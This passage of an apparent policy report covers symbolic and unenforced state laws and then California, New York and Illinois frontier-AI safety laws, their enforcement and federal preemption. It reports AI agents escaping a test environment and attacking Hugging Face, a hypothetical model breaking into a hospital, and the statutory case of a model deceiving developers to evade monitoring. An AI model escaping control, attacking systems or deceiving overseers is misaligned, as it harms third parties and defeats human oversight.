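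Immigration enforcement also complicates local decisions about cameras. When the New Orleans ordinance stalled, its sponsor's mayoral campaign said the city needed to study a new Louisiana law on cooperation with federal immigration authorities. A city that builds a face recognition network for its own police may not be able to control who else uses the results.

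## Why do legislatures pass laws they may never enforce, and what do such laws do?

Florida's ban on weather modification, the state cloning bans and the Texas drone law have together led to one known criminal case. Legislators could have expected few cases, since Florida had no licensed cloud seeders and nobody could clone a person when states began to ban it. Scholars trying to explain such laws have looked at what politicians and a worried public gain from them, and whether a law can change behavior just by declaring something wrong.

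### What legislators gain

In *Congress* (1974), the political scientist David Mayhew wrote that members of Congress try to get reelected by advertising their names, claiming credit for benefits such as a new dam, and taking positions. He defined position taking as "the public enunciation of a judgmental statement" on something political actors care about. A vote can be such a statement, and Mayhew thought introducing a bill probably counts too.

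Voters may believe a member of Congress who claims credit for a dam, but they will doubt that any one of 535 members curbed inflation. On large problems, a member therefore does better to take a popular position than to claim a result. *Beyond the Roll-Call Arena* (Highton and Rocca, 2005) quotes a later remark by Mayhew that politicians "often get rewarded for taking positions rather than achieving effects". Even a hopeless proposal can help a politician. Senator James Vardaman of Mississippi campaigned for years on repealing the Fifteenth Amendment, which forbids racial discrimination in voting, and never had to achieve the repeal.

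Legislators take little political risk in banning something nobody does, because no voter loses a job and no company loses a sale. Opposing the ban may be riskier. In 1973, 76 senators backed a measure to press the Soviet Union to let Jews emigrate without paying high exit fees. One senator explained that signing offended nobody, while refusing might. Similarly, probably few state legislators wanted to explain a vote against a ban on cloning babies. But legislators who sincerely opposed cloning would have voted the same way, so the votes alone don't show that Mayhew is right.

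The theory is hard to test because almost anything a politician does can count as a statement. It would be less plausible if legislators regularly worked on details that no voter would notice, or if they voted differently when a bill had a real chance of becoming law. LegBranch's *Honest messengers* describes a study that compared credible policy votes in Congress with a larger set that included hundreds of "messaging" votes and found no systematic difference. That fits Mayhew's view that members care about positions, but it also fits the simpler view that they mean what they say.

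The first point has better counterexamples. In *Congress as Problem Solver*, a later essay, Mayhew complains of "feckless position taking" but also lists problems that Congress worked on seriously, including the projected insolvency of Social Security in the early 1980s. Members of both parties agreed to $170 billion in tax increases and benefit cuts, which were unlikely to please voters. California's cloning law is a smaller example. Legislators ordered an expert study and then adopted its definition almost word for word, which they had no reason to do if they wanted only publicity.

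### What the public gets

Murray Edelman, another political scientist, was more interested in how the public reacts. *Symbols and Political Quiescence* (1960) distinguishes between an interest in resources, such as money or freedom to act, and an interest in symbols suggesting that a threat is under control. A company facing regulation usually cares about resources and watches the regulator closely. Many citizens want to know that somebody is dealing with the problem, and a new law may satisfy them.

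*The State as a Provider of Symbolic Outputs* (Edelman, 1973) argued that symbolic government acts reassure people most easily when many are anxious and the facts are hard to judge. Consumers would protest if private electric companies raised their rates whenever they pleased, but few object publicly when a state commission approves the same increases. Laws against pollution likewise reassured people worried about the environment, although it was usually unclear whether there was the money or will to enforce them. Edelman did not think politicians had to be cynical to reassure people this way, and he thought the most powerful symbols came from people who believed in them.

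If Edelman is right, public concern should often fall after a law passes, even if the problem remains. A German case fits this. In *Symbolic Environmental Legislation and Societal Self-Deception*, Newig (2007) treats Germany's 1995 Summer Smog Act as a model of symbolic legislation and contrasts it with a 1983 ordinance on large combustion plants. Public attention to summer smog dropped abruptly after the act, while interest in environmental problems normally fades more slowly. Newig also argues that citizens may be partly willing to let such laws deceive them.

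Florida's ban had the opposite effect and brought many complaints about the sky. Edelman's theory allows for this, since he wrote that government can arouse people as well as calm them, but the theory is of limited use unless it predicts which reaction will occur. The most likely explanation for the complaints is that the state set up a hotline and asked people to use it.

### Can a law work by making a statement?

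The legal scholar Cass Sunstein called the third idea the expressive function of law. In his account, a law can make a statement as well as control behavior directly, and the statement may change social norms. He argued that people should judge such a law by its effects and that a noble message was not enough.

Funk (2004), in *Is there an expressive function of Law?*, describes several ways in which an unenforced law might have an effect:

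- It may change what people want to do, because they feel a duty to obey.
- It may encourage them to criticize neighbors who break the law.
- It may give them information, as when a smoking ban suggests that smoke is dangerous.

Information can also mislead. A ban on spraying chemicals into the sky may suggest to some people that somebody is doing it.

The expressive theory would fail if behavior stayed the same after a legislature passed or repealed an unenforced law, or if it changed just as much in places without one. Before Funk's study, supporters relied mostly on anecdotes. In one, dog owners in Berkeley, California, supposedly began to clean up after their pets because of a law that hardly anyone enforced. Funk objected that the streets of San Francisco, which had no such law, might have become cleaner too.

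#### Swiss voting and the one-franc fine

Funk found a better test in Switzerland, where each of the 26 cantons, which are like states, organizes its own voting. In 1951, five cantons required citizens to vote and fined those who didn't a token amount, usually one Swiss franc, or less than a dollar. Four of them later abolished both the duty and the fine, at different times, while Schaffhausen kept both.

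Funk compared turnout in national parliamentary elections from 1951 to 1999, using 316 observations. The analysis controlled for permanent differences between cantons, national changes from one election to the next, population, age, education and unemployment. On average, turnout fell by six to ten percentage points when a canton abolished the duty to vote. The lower estimate gives more weight to cantons with more people.

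Funk tested whether voters were simply avoiding a one-franc fine by looking at postal voting, which saved people a trip to the polls and should have mattered more than a franc. Postal voting did not significantly increase turnout, so Funk concluded that citizens had probably responded to the duty itself. The abstract of the published version, *Is There An Expressive Function of Law?* (Funk 2007), reports the same main finding.

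Cantons differed widely from the average. This table gives the estimated extra turnout, in percentage points, while the duty was in force. Each range covers the estimates with and without weighting by population.

| Canton | Main estimate | Allowing for the canton's own trend |
|---|---|---|
| Aargau | 16.5 to 18.4 | 14.3 to 14.6 |
| St. Gallen | 7.4 to 10.7 | 0.5 |
| Thurgau | 4.7 to 7.9 | 1.0 to 4.2 |
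| Zurich | 0.7 to 1.5 | −5.7 to −5.2 |

Only Aargau provides solid evidence. Turnout there was about 80 percent before the change and had been moving in line with other cantons. In St. Gallen, much of the fall came before the canton abolished the duty, so low turnout may have caused the repeal. The right-hand column includes a correction for such trends, but Funk warns that it leaves little variation to study and could hide a real effect. Without Aargau, the population-weighted estimate falls to 3.2 points and is no longer statistically significant.

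Zurich had raised its fine from one franc to ten. Funk suggests that some citizens may then have seen the fine as the price of staying home and stopped feeling guilty, though evidence from one canton can't prove this.

The Swiss duty was also partly enforced. Citizens who failed to vote got a bill or an extra charge on their taxes, which reminded them of the duty, and the officials who collected the fines knew who they were. A recent experiment comes closer to a rule with no enforcement. In *The Democracy Premium in Expressive Law* (Hermstrüwer and Khesali, 2025), participants played a game in which they could steal. Revealing the outcome of a vote significantly reduced stealing. People may obey partly because they learn from a vote what others think, although a laboratory game is very different from a state statute.

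The Swiss study's most important limit for new technologies is that it concerned voting, which everyone already knew how to do and most people in Aargau considered normal. A ban on cloning babies can influence hardly anyone. The Texas drone law did change what newspapers did, but this was ordinary deterrence, because their editors and photographers were worried about lawsuits and prosecution, even if the risk was small.

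### How bills spread from state to state

Legislators often borrow laws from one another. Gilardi (2016) reports that scholars broadly agree on three ways policies spread. Governments learn from results elsewhere, they emulate governments they admire or resemble, and they compete for things such as business and jobs.

*The Mechanisms of Policy Diffusion* (Shipan and Volden, 2008) examined how three types of antismoking policy spread among the 675 largest US cities between 1975 and 2000. It found evidence that cities learned from earlier adopters, competed economically with nearby cities, imitated larger ones and were coerced by state governments. Imitation had a shorter-lived effect than the other mechanisms, according to its abstract. This may be because a city copies a larger neighbor soon after it acts or not at all, while evidence about how a law works remains useful for years.

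A law that nobody enforces offers little evidence of whether it works. When Florida banned weather modification a year after Tennessee, it could have learned that such a ban was politically safe, but not much about its effects. Mayhew describes members of Congress studying each other's elections in this way to see which positions are popular. In 1937 a minimum wage bill was stuck in a House committee until two Senate candidates who supported it won their primaries in Florida and Alabama. House members then rushed to sign the petition that freed the bill.

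Lobbyists and campaign groups can speed up copying by writing model bills and offering them to legislators in many states. To measure the practice, USA TODAY, the Arizona Republic and the Center for Public Integrity used text-matching software to compare nearly a million bills from all 50 states. According to Online Journalism Awards, USA TODAY's software found at least 10,000 bills over eight years that were almost entirely copied from model language. That is about 1% of the bills compared, and it excludes bills whose sponsors borrowed an idea but rewrote the text. Lawmakers who voted on the bills said they often did not know who had written them.

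Copying explains the number of bills better than the number of laws. Most of the recent state bills against geoengineering failed. If introducing a bill is a way to take a position, many sponsors may have got what they wanted without a vote. One member of Congress told an interviewer in the 1960s that he introduced about sixty bills a year and liked being able to tell people he had tried to do something about a problem years earlier.

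A small legislature saves time by borrowing another state's definitions, and companies can comply more easily when states' laws are similar. But copying also spreads drafting mistakes, and if no one has used the original law, there are no court decisions that could reveal those mistakes.

### How to tell a symbolic law from a dormant one

Some unused laws are symbolic, while others are dormant: an official could start enforcing them at any time. Four questions help tell them apart. Is there an identifiable person or company to regulate? Can anyone detect a violation? Does an official have the money and the duty to act? Is the penalty large enough to matter?

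| | Florida weather modification ban, 2025 | California cloning ban, 1997 | Texas drone law, 2013 | Texas face-data law, 2009 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone to regulate | No license applicants in at least ten years | Nobody close to cloning a child | Photographers and other drone pilots | Facebook, Google and many employers |
| A way to detect a breach | Hotline and monthly airport reports | Known would-be cloners announced their plans | Neighbors and police can see a drone | Facebook offered photo tagging openly |
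| An official with money and a duty | Department must screen complaints, at unknown cost | Health director could choose not to fine | State police arrested nobody in a decade | Attorney general could sue but did not have to |
| A penalty that matters | Up to five years in prison | Up to $1 million and loss of a business license | Criminal charges and private lawsuits | Up to $25,000 per violation |

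Florida has built the most elaborate enforcement system of the four, but no one appears to be violating its ban. The ban is therefore symbolic for now, however severe the penalty. The Texas face-data law covered many companies, but no official was required to enforce it. It lay dormant until an attorney general decided to sue, which made it a powerful law.

How soon an unused law could be used therefore depends on which item is missing. An election or a larger budget can produce a willing official within months, but a child can be cloned only if the technology changes. If cloning a person became practical, California could use its ban, and someone would then have to ask the four questions again.

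The test measures whether a state could enforce a law, not whether the law changes behavior. A one-franc fine for not voting fails the last question, yet the duty to vote seems to have raised turnout in Aargau. The Texas drone law does poorly on the third question, but newspapers obeyed it.

### Is an unused law worth having?

An early law can settle definitions before companies have much to lose. Illinois would probably have found it harder to protect face geometry after Facebook had offered photo tagging to millions of users. But legislators who write early have to guess, as the flawed definitions in several cloning bans show.

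Officials can also use a dormant law when they need it, as Texas did when it sued Meta in 2022. If the state had waited until then to pass its face-data law, it would have had trouble applying the law to what Facebook had already done.

There is less evidence that unused state laws push Congress to act. The state cloning bans did not lead to a federal one. State laws may even reduce the pressure on Congress if voters conclude that someone has already dealt with the problem.

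False reassurance is also the most general harm of an unenforced law. San Francisco residents could reasonably have believed that the city's ban had ended police face searches, but it had not. Florida's ban carries a different risk because it lends official support to a false belief about aircraft trails.

A ban can also reduce a state's expertise, because its officials lose contact with the people they used to license. That loss would be greater in Colorado or Utah, which have active cloud-seeding programs, than it was in Florida.

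Vague or broad bans also discourage lawful activity, especially among people with something to lose. This harm can begin long before a law does any good, as it did for news photographers in Texas.

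## What do the state frontier-AI laws require, and have they been enforced?

Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed the state's first frontier-AI safety bill, SB 1047, in September 2024, partly because he thought it might give the public a false sense of security. A year later he signed a milder bill, SB 53. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and the governor of Illinois signed SB 315 in July 2026.

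All three laws require the largest AI developers to publish a safety framework explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risks, and to report serious incidents to the state. None of them prohibits a company from releasing a model on the grounds that it is too dangerous. Only California's law was in force in 2026, so there is less than a year of enforcement to examine.

### From SB 1047 to SB 53

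State senator Scott Wiener wrote both California bills. SB 1047 would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or comparable damage. It would also have required them to have a way to shut a model down completely, and allowed the attorney general to sue them if a model caused such harm. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) recalls that eight of the state's members of Congress intervened against the bill, which was unusual for a state matter.

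Newsom objected in his veto message that the bill singled out the largest and most expensive models, whether or not anyone used them for risky purposes, while smaller models might be just as dangerous. SB 53 also covers only the largest models, so this objection can't fully explain why he accepted it. The two bills differed more in what they required developers to do.

The new approach came from a group of experts who reported to Newsom in 2025. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, explains that the state trusts companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, while public bodies check the companies' claims. According to a California Legislature analysis, three advocacy groups sponsored the bill: Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project.

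The California Legislature gave its reasons in the text of *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025). It was worried about hacking, biological attacks and loss of control. It found that the leading developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily, but that some did not report enough, or consistently enough, to protect the public. It wanted to spare smaller companies for now and acknowledged that the state might have to regulate them later.

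OpenAI opposed SB 53 (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reported that technology industry lobbying had weakened the law and that legislators had traded away safety and liability provisions. Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025, and called it a blueprint for other states (Future of Privacy Forum, *California's SB 53*).

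### New York and Illinois follow

In June 2025, New York's legislature passed a stronger bill than California's. It would have banned the deployment of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on December 19, but only after she and legislators agreed on changes, known as chapter amendments, that they would pass later. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53*, the amendments removed the deployment ban, cut the maximum penalties to $1 million and $3 million, and replaced much of the bill with California's definitions. The legislature adopted them in March 2026, so summaries of the earlier bill may not match the current law.

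A bipartisan majority in Illinois went further than the other two states by requiring annual independent audits. Governor JB Pritzker signed the bill on July 6, 2026. JURIST's *Illinois governor enacts legislation holding AI companies accountable for safety risks* (2026) reports that he called Illinois a "national leader in setting guardrails for responsible innovation and growth". OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill, while trade groups worried about liability, auditing standards and the effect on open-source work, according to Particle News. Before passing the bill, legislators specified who could conduct the audits, added protection for trade secrets, postponed the audits to 2028 and ruled out private lawsuits.

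California's earlier law helps explain the two companies' support. A developer that already publishes a framework in one state can use most of it in another, and a common set of rules costs less to follow than three different ones. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) argues that the three states have in effect created a national framework without Congress.

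Illinois could not have learned much from California's results, because SB 53 had been in force for only six months and California had not yet published its first summary of incidents.

### The three laws compared

The New York column below describes the act as amended. For Illinois, Latham & Watkins is the source for the penalties and the start of the audits, Wilson Sonsini for the delayed start for frameworks, and Particle News for the incident deadline. Particle News described the bill before Pritzker signed it.

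| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier model | Trained with more than 10^26 operations | Same | Same |
| Who has the heaviest duties | Developers with annual revenue above $500 million | Same | Same |
| Catastrophic harm | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property damage, in one incident | Nearly identical | Closely follows California |
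| Published documents | Safety framework, and a transparency report for each new model | Same | Similar, with frameworks due from 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after forming a reasonable belief that it happened | 72 hours |
| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and attorney general |
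| If people are in imminent danger | 24 hours, to a suitable authority | 24 hours | Developer must alert law enforcement |
| Independent audit | Not required | Not required | Every year from 2028 |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes, for safety staff | None in the act | Yes, with extra duties on internal reporting |
| Who can seek penalties | Attorney general | Attorney general; the financial department can also fine developers that do not register | Attorney general |
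| Maximum penalty per violation | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| In force | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027, with frameworks and audits a year later |

The computing threshold is high. A chip that performs a quadrillion (10^15) operations a second would take about 3,200 years to reach 10^26 operations, though 10,000 such chips could get there in under four months. California's count includes any later training the developer adds to an earlier model.

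California's definition of catastrophic risk also requires the deaths or damage to come from a model that gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escapes the control of its developer or user, or carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight. The definition excludes falls in a company's share price and harm from information that people could easily have found elsewhere.

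A California safety framework must cover ten subjects. They include the level of capability at which a model becomes dangerous, what the company will do when a model reaches it, the use of outside evaluators, and the protection of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. The framework must also cover models a company uses only internally. A large developer must summarize any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use and send the summary to the state every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses.

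New York adds a registration system. A large developer may not operate a frontier model in the state until it has filed a statement with the Department of Financial Services saying who owns the company and whom to contact. A developer that files the statement late or not at all can owe up to $1,000 a day. The department can also write rules that require further reports, a power that California's agencies lack.

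Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) also notes that Illinois bars its cities from regulating AI. California's narrower bar covers local rules on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. Neither state is therefore likely to see local ordinances like those cities passed on drones and facial recognition.

### An incident under SB 53, step by step

Suppose a large developer in San Francisco is testing an unreleased model. On March 1, 2027, the model gets out of its test environment and breaks into a hospital's computers. The hospital has to turn away an ambulance, and a patient is injured. On March 3, a security engineer at the company traces the break-in to the model.

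1. **Someone has to notice.** California has no inspectors inside AI companies. The engineer found this incident, but the hospital might have found it first. The company's deadline runs from the day it discovers the incident, so a company that monitors its models poorly gets more time. Its framework must describe how it identifies incidents, however, and it breaks the law if it ignores its own procedure.
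2. **The company decides whether the incident counts.** This one does, because the developer lost control of a frontier model and someone was hurt. Had the hospital lost only data and a day's work, the company would probably have had nothing to report.
3. **It warns the authorities if danger continues.** If the model is still in the hospital's network and could kill or seriously injure someone, the company has until March 4 to tell the police or another suitable authority.
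4. **It reports to the state by March 18.** The Office of Emergency Services needs the date, a short description, the reason the incident qualifies and whether it involved internal use. The hospital can send its own report. The office must review the developer's report but can choose whether to review the hospital's.
5. **The engineer can go to the attorney general.** The act protects employees who work on the risk of such incidents if they reasonably believe that the company has broken the law or poses a specific and substantial danger. If the company retaliates, the engineer can sue and recover legal fees. An accountant who overheard the story would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.
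6. **The public learns very little.** The report is exempt from the state's public records law. The office can share it with the legislature, the governor, other state agencies or the federal government. It must also publish a yearly summary without names. Readers of the next one, probably in January 2028, might learn that an incident of this kind had happened but not which company was responsible.
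7. **The attorney general can sue over a broken duty.** If the company reported late, lied or failed to follow its framework, it could owe up to $1 million for each violation. If it did everything the act requires, it owes nothing under SB 53, even though its model caused an injury.

The patient could still sue under ordinary injury law, which SB 53 leaves in place. If the company also operated the model in New York, it would have to report there within 72 hours of reasonably believing an incident had occurred. A company that operates nationally may follow the shorter deadline everywhere.

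California's law requires smaller frontier developers, like large ones, to report incidents and publish a basic transparency report, but its section on penalties applies only to large developers.

### The enforcement record to December 2026

No known lawsuit seeks a penalty specifically under SB 53. There is also no official count of incidents, because individual reports are confidential and the state's first yearly summary is not due until January 2027. It is therefore unclear whether companies have filed any reports in 2026.

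Companies have to post their frameworks online. The published frameworks are weak evidence that the law changed anything, because the leading developers published such documents before they had to. SB 53's main contribution was to make the frameworks enforceable, so a developer that violates its own framework now breaks the law.

#### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public test of that rule came in February 2026, when the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 by breaking its own safety commitments in releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that this was the first model OpenAI had rated "high" for cybersecurity risk under its Preparedness Framework. A company spokesperson disputed the allegation and said OpenAI was "confident in our compliance with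 frontier safety laws, including SB 53."

Nolan writes that a violation could expose OpenAI to millions of dollars in penalties. At $1 million per violation, the state would have to prove several violations to collect that much. The attorney general has not made a public finding that settles the dispute.

Even so, the complaint shows how the law can work without an inspector. An outside group could compare a company's release with its published promises and make a specific accusation, but it could not force the company to hand over internal records, nor could it sue under SB 53.

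#### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents, according to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*. OpenAI says it learned it had lost control of the agents only when Hugging Face told it days later.

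This was close to what California's legislators had feared, but the state said it did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, Pho reports. The wording of the act makes that plausible. A "critical safety incident" is one of four things:

- somebody gains access to a model's weights, or alters or steals them, and a person is hurt or killed as a result;
- a catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm;
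- a developer loses control of a model and a person is hurt or killed;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

The attack is not known to have injured anyone or caused $1 billion in damage, so deception is the only remaining ground for requiring a report. But deception does not count under the act if it occurs during an evaluation designed to provoke it, and the state would also have to show that the deception materially increased the risk of catastrophe. An AI system can therefore break into another company for days without creating a duty to report.

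Wiener told Pho's outlet, Mission Local, that Newsom should have signed the original bill. OpenAI also changed its position. In August it said California should amend SB 53 "to expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). Illinois had copied most of California's definitions by then, so its law may well have the same gap.

State attorneys general acted without waiting for an amendment. A coalition of 15 states demanded an explanation from OpenAI (Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*). On August 24 the Alabama Attorney General's Office (2026) announced a subpoena. California opened a formal investigation in September and served its own subpoena at the end of that month (Duball, *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*).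 Cheng (2026) reported in *Rob Bonta* that Bonta, California's attorney general, said his team was also "looking very closely" at Anthropic.

On November 16, 2026, Bonta sued OpenAI. His complaint alleges that the company used a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous, misled the public about its safeguards and failed to follow its own policies. It also alleges that OpenAI answered subpoenas mostly with public material and redacted messages, and that the company admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. No court has ruled on these allegations. OpenAI replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" for a problem that every major AI lab has identified (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*).

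The first page of the complaint lists claims for unfair competition and public nuisance, both under general California statutes much older than SB 53. Some of the allegations resemble violations of SB 53, which bans materially false statements about catastrophic risk and requires large developers to follow their frameworks. But the older laws probably suited Bonta better, because he wants a court order that changes how OpenAI tests its models, and SB 53's own remedy is a fine.

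States without a frontier-AI law, such as Alabama, Pennsylvania and Florida, could act too. Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI in June over the safety of ChatGPT. States therefore did not need SB 53 to investigate the company. The law might have helped them more if it had defined an incident more broadly, because California would then have received reports on many of the 80 losses of control without having to fight over subpoenas.

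#### Staff and money

SB 53 gives the Office of Emergency Services and the attorney general new work but sets aside no money for it. New York and Illinois instead charge large developers fees to cover the cost of administering their laws, which protects the programs somewhat from budget cuts. State weather boards had no such protection in the 1970s and 1980s.

It is unclear how many permanent enforcement staff California has. The complaint against OpenAI names eight state lawyers besides Bonta, and the Office of Emergency Services has recruited Michael Chen, a contributor to the *Trust but Verify* report. Neither fact shows whether the state could check a company's technical claims by itself.

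### How large is a $1 million fine?

If OpenAI takes in $50 billion a year, that is about $95,000 a minute. This table converts several sums into time at that rate.

| Sum | Time OpenAI needs to take it in |
|---|---|
| $1 million, California's maximum for one violation | About 10 minutes |
| $3 million, the maximum for a repeat violation in New York or Illinois | About 32 minutes |
| $30 million, New York's maximum for a repeat violation before the amendments | About 5 hours |
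| $1.4 billion, Meta's settlement with Texas over face data | About 10 days |

The fine matters more to a smaller company. A developer with $500 million in annual revenue, the smallest that the penalties could reach, would take in $1 million in about 17 hours.

Penalties for repeated violations could add up, but SB 53 does not explain how to count violations. If a developer fails to publish a framework for 100 days, a court might count one violation or 100. Illinois had the same problem with fingerprint scans. The potential total is much smaller under SB 53, because a developer publishes only a few frameworks and reports a year, whereas Texas could multiply its $25,000 penalty by millions of faces. If OpenAI's revenue is $50 billion, California would need to prove 500 violations, each with the maximum penalty, to reach 1 percent of it.

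Companies also have reasons beyond the fine to comply. A finding that a company lied about safety would be news around the world. Hospitals, banks and government agencies could require compliance with state safety laws in their contracts, and losing a large customer would cost a company far more than $1 million. Employees may also refuse to work for a company that breaks its commitments, or report it.

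Texas newspapers stopped using drones even though the police had arrested nobody, so a law can change behavior without fines. But the newspapers could easily give up drones. AI developers compete to release models quickly, and a delay may hurt them more than bad publicity. OpenAI's request for a stronger law suggests that public pressure did affect it, but that pressure followed an attack on another company, and no SB 53 report was needed to reveal the attack.

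Employees are probably the more important check, because outsiders can't see most of what a framework covers. If a company promises to test every model for a dangerous ability but skips one test, perhaps only a few dozen people will know. SB 53 protects many of those people, but New York's act has no whistleblower provision. From 2027, the California attorney general must summarize employees' reports each year, again without names.

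### Should the law set a minimum standard?

SB 53 requires a company to describe how it handles dangerous capabilities but does not set a limit on how dangerous they may be. Suppose one developer promises never to release a model that could teach a novice to make nerve gas, and another promises to "consider appropriate safeguards". Both can comply, but the stricter developer takes the greater legal risk because a court can easily tell when it has broken its promise. The law may therefore encourage developers to make vague promises.

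The law places some limits on vagueness. A framework must address all ten subjects, and the attorney general could argue that an empty one does not comply. A company may weaken a commitment, but if the change is material, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days, so outsiders can see what changed. Ziosi lists the required level of detail among the questions California has yet to settle.

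Illinois's audits address a different weakness. An auditor checks a developer's compliance each year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*), which should make it harder for the developer to ignore its framework in private but does not make a weak framework stronger.

Defenders of the transparency approach reply that legislators don't know enough to write detailed standards. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can follow. Ziosi similarly argues that if the state acts too early, it may lock in rules that don't work, and if it waits, people may get hurt. Company disclosures could give legislators the evidence to write better rules later. One contributor to that report has since joined Anthropic and one of its advisers has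 joined OpenAI, but the report doesn't simply defend the industry, since it argues that California must make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents.

The attack on Hugging Face gives both sides some support. SB 53's definition of an incident, one of the few detailed rules in the act, looked too narrow within seven months of taking effect, which supports the claim that fixed rules become outdated. But the definition also determines what evidence the state collects. If it excludes the most informative events, legislators will not learn what they need to know, and transparency will be a poor substitute for a standard.

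California's procedure for updating its law doesn't cover the definition of a critical safety incident. From January 2027, the Department of Technology must recommend changes each year to the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. The legislature would have to vote on any change. New York's financial department could move faster by using its power to require additional reports.

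A minimum standard would not have to be highly technical. New York's original ban on unreasonably risky releases set one in general terms, much as negligence law does for other industries. Courts would have had to decide what was unreasonable after a release, perhaps with rival experts, and companies would have had little certainty beforehand. That uncertainty is a drawback, but the law already leaves carmakers and drug companies with it. States therefore had an option besides transparency requirements and a detailed rulebook that would soon be out of date.

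### Regulating companies that already exist

These laws regulate a few well-known companies that are already in business, whereas Florida's weather modification ban and California's cloning ban had nobody to regulate. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, have offices in San Francisco, publish documents under the new laws and negotiate over the text of the next ones, so officials who want to enforce SB 53 know which companies to contact.

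The lack of penalties in California doesn't mean the same thing as in Florida, where there was probably nothing to prosecute. California's attorney general alleges that a regulated company lost control of its agents dozens of times. If the state's first summary in January 2027 lists no incidents, that would be better evidence of how the act defines an incident than of how safe the models are.

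## Will federal law displace the state frontier-AI laws?

No federal law had displaced a state frontier-AI law by early December 2026. Congress had not passed a statute on the subject, and neither the Justice Department nor any developer was known to have challenged California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act or Illinois's SB 315 in court. But members of both parties want a national standard, and the sponsors of the leading bill wrote it with these three laws in mind.

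### From a moratorium to an executive order

In May 2025, the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most laws on AI models, AI systems and automated decisions for ten years. The bill offered no federal safety rules in exchange. State lawmakers, attorneys general, consumer advocates and some Republicans opposed the moratorium. In July the Senate voted 99–1 to remove it, according to eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance*.

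Republicans tried again to block state AI laws through the annual defense bill but gave up in December (*Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill*). On December 11, President Trump signed Executive Order 14365 against state AI laws. In March 2026, the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, had led the move to strip the moratorium, but her AI bill also has a section on preemption.

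The executive order does not cancel any state law. The Supremacy Clause puts the Constitution, federal statutes and treaties above state law, but an executive order is only an instruction from the president to federal officials. A federal agency's rule can preempt state law only if Congress has authorized the agency to make it, and Congress has not authorized any agency to set safety standards for frontier models. SB 53 still became binding on developers three weeks after Trump signed the order.

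The order can still cause problems for states. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), it required the Justice Department to set up an AI Litigation Task Force solely to challenge state AI laws, and it cut off part of the federal broadband money for states with "onerous" AI laws. The task force has to persuade a judge that a state law violates the Constitution or a federal statute, just as a private company would. The loss of money is a more direct threat, though a state could argue that Congress set the conditions for those grants and did not mention AI.

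The order also gave a role to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, on the theory that a state law may force a developer to alter truthful answers and so deceive its customers, which federal law prohibits. In July 2026, the commissioners voted 2–0 to seek comments on a policy statement under which a law like Colorado's AI Act would be "impliedly preempted" where it conflicts with federal regulation. EPIC replied that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law. Colorado had already repealed that act, as Sequeira (2026) noted in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*. The deception theory would hardly affect SB 53, because a published safety framework does not change a model's answers.

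### The June draft and its three-year preemption

Anthropic's announcement of Mythos in April 2026 changed the debate. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who had supported the moratorium, had spent months looking for a Democrat to join him on a preemption bill. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) reports that Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, agreed and gave Mythos's hacking abilities as her reason. On June 4 they released a 269-page draft of the Great American AI Act (Axios, *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI*, 2026).

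Unlike the moratorium, the draft would impose federal duties in place of the state laws. Office of Rep. Trahan's *The Great American AI Act discussion draft* (2026) would bar any state law "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model" for three years. "Development" covers what a developer does before releasing a model, such as choosing its training goals, training it and deciding whether it is safe enough to release. States could keep laws that apply to everyone, ordinary injury claims, and laws on what happens at or after a model's release.

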